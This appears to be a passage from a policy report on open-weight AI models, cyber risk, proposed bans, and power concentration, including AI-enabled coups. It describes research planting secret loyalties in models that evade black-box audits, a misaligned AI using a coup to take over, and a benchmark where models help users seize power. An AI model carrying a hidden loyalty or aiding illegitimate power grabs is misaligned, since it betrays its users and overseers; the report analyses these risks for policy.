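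The comparison with American models also needs care, because the institutes switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full skill, which the public can't do. An attacker choosing a tool in July could have used a stronger closed model that blocked much of what he wanted, or Kimi K3, which was weaker but whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting what he asked. Kimi K3's marginal risk depends more on how it compares with what that attacker could already use than on its distance from the frontier.

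Releasing the weights made Kimi K3 easier to evaluate. The institutes could run only some of their tests on it because of how Moonshot hosted it. Moonshot has since released the weights, TechInformed reports, so anyone with enough chips can now test the model for as long as they like, whereas METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for that kind of testing time.

### Has the added harm appeared?

Epoch AI's October test of GLM 5.3 is the clearest demonstration of what an attacker could do with a downloadable model. Firefox is open source, so a repair can appear in its public code before the update reaches users, and the repair gives clues about the flaw. In the test, GLM 5.3 worked backward from such repairs and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Firefox has more than 200 million users, according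 to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Anthropic found that its own publicly available models, whose weights are closed, could also turn published security fixes into attacks when it switched off their safeguards. It tested them on Firefox partly because the browser updates itself, which makes it close to the best case for defenders. Software that someone has to update manually would stay exposed for longer.

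A working attack is also only one stage of a crime. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, points out that a hacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Earlier in October, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had been open-weight in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of new harm.

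A run of disclosures of critical flaws then followed, which people online called "Black October". Two of the flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the industry works. The PHP flaws provide little evidence about open weights either way, since security researchers had found them with OpenAI's and Google's models. SC Media UK reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

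Lambert may be treating GLM-5.3 as a test of Mythos-level cyber capability, which it hadn't quite reached. His dates imply that it was released by about mid-September. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the model level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which probably means February or March, just before Mythos. The public record of attacks is also incomplete, because companies often discover a break-in months later and usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

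### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 also set off a political fight. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, possibly by sanctioning labs it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. American companies responded with the Microsoft-led open letter of July 24, which more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3.

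Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the signers argue that closed models are not inherently safer, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that if society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company can.

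In Anthropic's reply of July 27, Amodei rejected a ban and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry them out. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States has, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

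The two documents agree that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They differ most on what should count as evidence. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm can work with a closed model, because its developer can still withdraw it, but with an open-weight model the evidence would come too late for that. But a test before release shows only what a model can do, not how many people would misuse it, so a strict rule could block useful models over harms that would never have happened.

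Amodei's tests would also affect open and closed developers differently. When Anthropic found dangerous skills in its strongest model, it could still sell a filtered version as Fable 5. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on such filters, so it might have to weaken the model or keep it closed. A test that applies equally to everyone could therefore work much like a ban on the strongest open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes the broader accusation that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

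Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run open-weight models, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent chips out. DoorDash and Uber, which also signed, benefit as customers from cheap models. Other signers make money by hosting open-weight models or investing in start-ups that build on them. OpenAI and Google, which signed late, mostly sell closed models but also publish smaller open-weight ones.

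Anthropic doesn't publish weights, and a cheap model like Kimi K3 competes with the access it sells. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hurt its Chinese competitors even without a ban. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but said that had never been his goal. His rejection of a ban is some evidence for this, since a ban would have helped Anthropic more than anything he proposed.

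### What defenders can do with six months

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. It estimated that gap at four to seven months for cyber skills. General skills may spread faster, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a lag of only 93 days for the leading open-weight model on December 3.

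Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day and publish a repair at once. If half of the machines that still need it install it every *h* weeks, then after *t* weeks:

share still exposed = (1/2)^(*t* ÷ *h*)

The values of *h* in this table are invented but plausible.

| System | *h* | Still exposed after 4 weeks | Still exposed after 26 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser that updates itself | 1 week | 6% | Almost none |
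| Office server | 8 weeks | 71% | 11% |
| Hospital equipment | 26 weeks | 90% | 50% |

Six months is plenty of time to update a browser but far too little to update a hospital's systems. The timing of a fix's publication also matters. If a downloadable model can turn the fix into an attack, as GLM 5.3 did, users have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw it repairs.

Security companies have responded by keeping fixes secret for longer. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes arrangements in which paying subscribers or approved members get a fix before the public learns of the flaw. This protects those groups but leaves everyone else exposed for longer, and it makes the security of free software depend partly on who can pay.

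Vaccines are much slower. In 2020, even with enormous public funding, the first American authorization of a vaccine came 11 months after the new coronavirus's genetic sequence was published. A year after that, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

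Early access to a model also helps vaccine makers less than it helps programmers. A programmer can use the model to find and fix a software flaw before anyone attacks it, but a vaccine maker can't know which virus an attacker will choose. Stocks of masks, better ventilation and checks on orders for custom DNA would help against many viruses, but governments and companies would have to start on them long before a dangerous model appeared. So even if a six-month lag makes it reasonable to release a model with strong hacking skills, the same lag could be much too short for a model with equally strong skills in biology.

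### The case for resilience

Resilience means making society harder to damage, whatever tools attackers have. The Stimson Center argued in June that limits on access could work only briefly, because open-weight models and foreign closed ones would soon match Mythos. It called for more resources for repairing software, and suggested security tools that detect a break-in from unusual behavior, even if the flaw used was previously unknown.

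Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar conclusion. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defense in addition to making the models themselves behave well. They call resilience the most neglected of these. Resilience also works against stolen models and secret government ones, which no rule about publishing weights would stop.

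Downloadable models can help defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

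Papadatos's point is also a problem for Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. Their argument is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden transformation. But large organizations run most of the defenses, while a criminal gang is small and has few rules to follow, so if both get the same model on the same day, the gang will probably use it first.

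Delay and resilience can support each other, because a delay helps only if defenders use the time. The Stimson Center sees them as competing for money and attention. They may compete for officials' attention, but testing a model before release costs far less than replacing old hospital equipment, so they shouldn't compete much for money.

### Could a ban work?

A ban could apply to the people who use open-weight models, the companies that host them or the developers who publish them. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would be the easiest to enforce, but as Amodei points out, it wouldn't stop criminals. It would also deprive those businesses of cheap tools. The think tank Brookings compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, blames those tariffs for higher prices, and warns that other countries could retaliate.

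A ban on hosting would do more to stop criminals. Tech Policy Press argues that they would need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon to run the model, and that both are subject to American law. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 expensive chips, so a small gang would probably have to rent them. A foreign government wouldn't need to rent, and a gang could try to rent from a cloud company abroad.

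Such a ban would have to start before anyone published the weights. The compressed version of Kimi K3 is about 1,400 gigabytes, which a server with a one-gigabit connection can download in just over three hours. After that, people can pass copies around privately. The cloud companies' control would also weaken with time, since models small enough for a gaming computer have tended to match the skills of frontier models within a year.

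Stopping developers from publishing weights would prevent the problem at its source, but each government can stop only the developers it controls. In the United States, the courts might block such a restriction. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government limited room to act. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they do.

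Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still help at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are one such point, because a developer with fewer chips will take longer to build a dangerous model. CNAS similarly wants the US government to act directly against China's developers, and opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

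A narrower rule would require tests before release and block only the models that failed. It would keep most open-weight models available but would need China's cooperation. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. No such arrangement existed in July. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and neither could make a Chinese company wait.

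## Can concentration itself be a danger?

A few people who controlled AI much stronger than today's might be able to seize power with far less help than past plotters needed. No such attempt is publicly known, and AI can't yet run an army or a civil service. Concentration already creates a more ordinary danger, because a flaw, an outage or a government order can affect thousands of institutions at once if they all depend on the same model or cloud.

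### A coup that needs fewer people

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can refuse illegal orders, so anyone who wants to seize power has to persuade, pay or frighten a lot of people. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle for a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company. They describe three mechanisms, which a plot could combine: AI workers that replace human ones, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to superior capabilities.

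### AI workers in place of soldiers and officials

AI workers could make a coup possible only if they could do the jobs of soldiers, police and officials, institutions gave them those jobs, and they obeyed their leader even when ordered to break the law.

Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but governments are already arguing about the terms of its use. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly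 how the military used Claude.

Limiting AI to "all lawful uses" is safe only if somebody judges whether an order is lawful. In a human army, soldiers are partly responsible for that. If AI replaced them, the remaining checks would be models trained to refuse illegal orders, laws requiring a person to approve the use of force, and different suppliers for different parts of the armed forces.

The plotters of a coup would also risk giving a misaligned AI its own chance to take over. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' post points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it.

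### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly serve a particular person or group. For the loyalty to be useful in a coup, the developer's staff and anyone who tested the model would have to miss it, and customers would have to give the model enough authority to affect the outcome. Concentration makes hidden loyalties more dangerous because a few developers supply so many institutions. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to successors it helped build.

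No commercial model is publicly known to have a secret loyalty. But Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted one in a model and found that outside testing mostly missed it, while checks of the training data could find it.

The Pentagon raised a related fear when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, saying it couldn't trust the company to keep its models sound. The district court found no reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. That concession suggests the government can't easily confirm whose interests any supplier's model serves.

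A developer could make a hidden loyalty harder to plant by requiring several people to approve each change to the training data and by keeping records that no single executive can alter. Customers could limit the damage by buying from more than one developer.

### Exclusive access

To seize power through exclusive access to a powerful capability, a group would need a large lead over everyone who might stop it, and would have to keep that lead long enough to use it. Davidson and colleagues give the example of hacking autonomous weapons. Coups have often succeeded with few troops because the rest of the army didn't intervene. If armed forces relied heavily on autonomous systems, a group with superior hacking skills could disable some of those systems and take over others during a political crisis.

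Armed forces don't appear to rely on fully autonomous systems to that extent yet. But Anthropic has already restricted Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at hacking, to organizations it chose. It chose defenders, which made this kind of attack harder, but no law required it to choose them.

The main check on this danger is that rivals are close behind, so an exclusive capability has tended to last months at most. If AI-assisted research gave one developer a lead of several years, this check would disappear, and governments would have to make sure others had access too.

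### Fewer people inside the company

AI companies still depend on their employees, so they can't easily ignore them. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter about controlling the pace of AI. An employee can also object to a decision, resign or warn the public.

Suppose an executive wants to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI model, and each person who would have to know about it has a 5% chance of exposing the plan. If 100 people would have to know, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and only five people would have to know, the chance rises to 77%. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, whereas real colleagues influence one another. Even so, a smaller group is easier to keep quiet, bribe or threaten.

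This shift could happen without anyone intending it, because AI workers may be cheaper and faster than engineers, and a company that keeps people involved in every step may fall behind one that doesn't. Boards, journalists and regulators would also lose influence, because much of what they know about a company comes from its staff. The people most likely to keep their influence are executives, senior research directors and any government officials who work closely with them.

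Automation could also have the opposite effect for a while. If AI makes each researcher more productive, a company has a reason to hire more of them. The company could also assign AI workers to look for misconduct and report it, but they would be a weak check on anyone who could change their instructions.

A highly automated AI company would be easier for a government to commandeer because officials would have fewer engineers to win over. Today, officials who took over an AI lab would need its engineers to keep working, and the engineers could refuse. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions. He designated the company a supply chain risk instead. Forcing a company to supply a product is much less drastic than taking it over, but the threat shows that a government may not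 accept a developer's refusal.

### When one failure reaches everyone

When many organizations rely on the same supplier, an accident there can disrupt many of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. AI could fail in a similar way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, and warns that a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once.

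Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and each model fails for one day a year. Each hospital loses one day a year whether they all use the same model or split evenly among ten. But with ten models, a failure usually affects only 100 hospitals, and the other hospitals can take their urgent patients, while with one model all 1,000 fail on the same day. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar result from 2021, when Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

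A government order can cut off customers' access to a model, just as an outage can. The June export order did this to Fable 5's customers. Earlier, on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the dispute over military use.

An institution can protect itself against outages and orders by keeping a second supplier ready or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. This does less to protect it against mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Comparing two models' answers would therefore have revealed only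 40% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, their assumptions give these results:

| How the employers rank applicants | Share of applicants whom nobody interviews |
| --- | --- |
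| All use the same model | 75% |
| Each uses a model chosen at random | About 20% |
| Each ranks applicants at random | 0.3% |

Using different models helps a great deal, but many people still get no interviews. Some of them may be unsuited to the job, in which case the models should agree. Random ranking is also a strange ideal for an employer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that the amount of excess agreement a study finds depends on how it defines independence and which models and questions it includes.

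The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors moved together perfectly. Some correlation is expected, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. A comparison with independent human forecasters would better show how much of the correlation comes from AI.

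### What stands in the way of a seizure of power?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that AI that replaces people also replaces those who would have resisted. But most of those people still have their jobs, and companies, courts and governments still constrain one another.

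In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over his department. Competition therefore limited Anthropic's power over the military, but it also let the military look for a supplier that would accept the uses Anthropic had refused.

The courts have only partly restrained the government. On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The judge also blocked the government-wide ban. A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

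Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Even so, the August ruling came six months after the president's order, and Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win, and courts might act too late to stop a coup, which could be over in days.

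A government has much stronger tools against a company. It can arrest executives, cut off a data center's power or, as in June, take a model offline within hours. These tools are useless if the head of government is the one seizing power.

Releasing the strongest models to everyone would reduce any one group's advantage, but it would give dangerous capabilities to terrorists and criminals. It would also do little against a government that used AI workers, because a citizen running the same model on a few chips can't match an agency running a million copies.

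Several powerful developers could check one another without releasing their models publicly. If three labs have similar models, each can find and repair flaws that another might exploit, which is one reason to be wary of merging the labs into a single project. This works only if the labs are independent, but Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the NSA privately approached several labs with the same kind of request. So rival labs are probably a better check on a rogue executive than on a government that can pressure all of them.

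### Comparing the remedies

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that none has exclusive access. Congress could use a strong model to examine the executive branch's conduct, for example, and courts could use one to search evidence. In a small precedent, Anthropic agreed in August 2025 with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to offer Claude to all three branches. But that agency belongs to the executive branch, so a president might be able to cut off Congress and the courts by canceling one agreement. Separate contracts would be safer. If the branches also chose different developers, a hidden loyalty or an outage would be less likely to affect them all.

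Published rules for model behavior address AI workers more directly, because they can specify when a model should refuse its own leader. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Claude's rules forbid it from helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) to guide the model's training, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

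These rules haven't made models consistently cautious. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help gaining power at someone else's expense. On average, the models refused 23.6% of the requests. They refused 13.8% when one person would lose out and 41.3% when a whole society would, so they seem to respond to the scale of the harm. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

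A low refusal rate isn't necessarily bad. The requests named no illegal methods, and some concerned workplaces or works of fiction, where helping could be reasonable. Martorell and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning, which might have changed some answers. The large differences between models are more worrying. Across all requests about shifting power, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so a plotter could choose a more compliant model.

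A company can also change its rules. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution doesn't say who may amend it or who must approve changes. It also covers only Anthropic's main production models. A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that good rules for the public model offer little reassurance if a stronger internal model does the company's research and lobbying under different rules. A critic in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person hides the real power of the company that builds and configures it. Rules would bind a company more tightly if they covered internal models and if outsiders had to approve changes to the parts about seizing power.

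Auditors could check models for hidden loyalties, which neither shared access nor published rules would reveal. Testing a finished model works poorly for this, so they would need to see the training data and the record of who changed it. Developers guard both closely, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator may get such access only on the company's terms. A law could require developers to grant access, but an auditor who answered only to the president would be a poor safeguard against a plot by the president. Auditors who also reported to Congress would be harder to silence.
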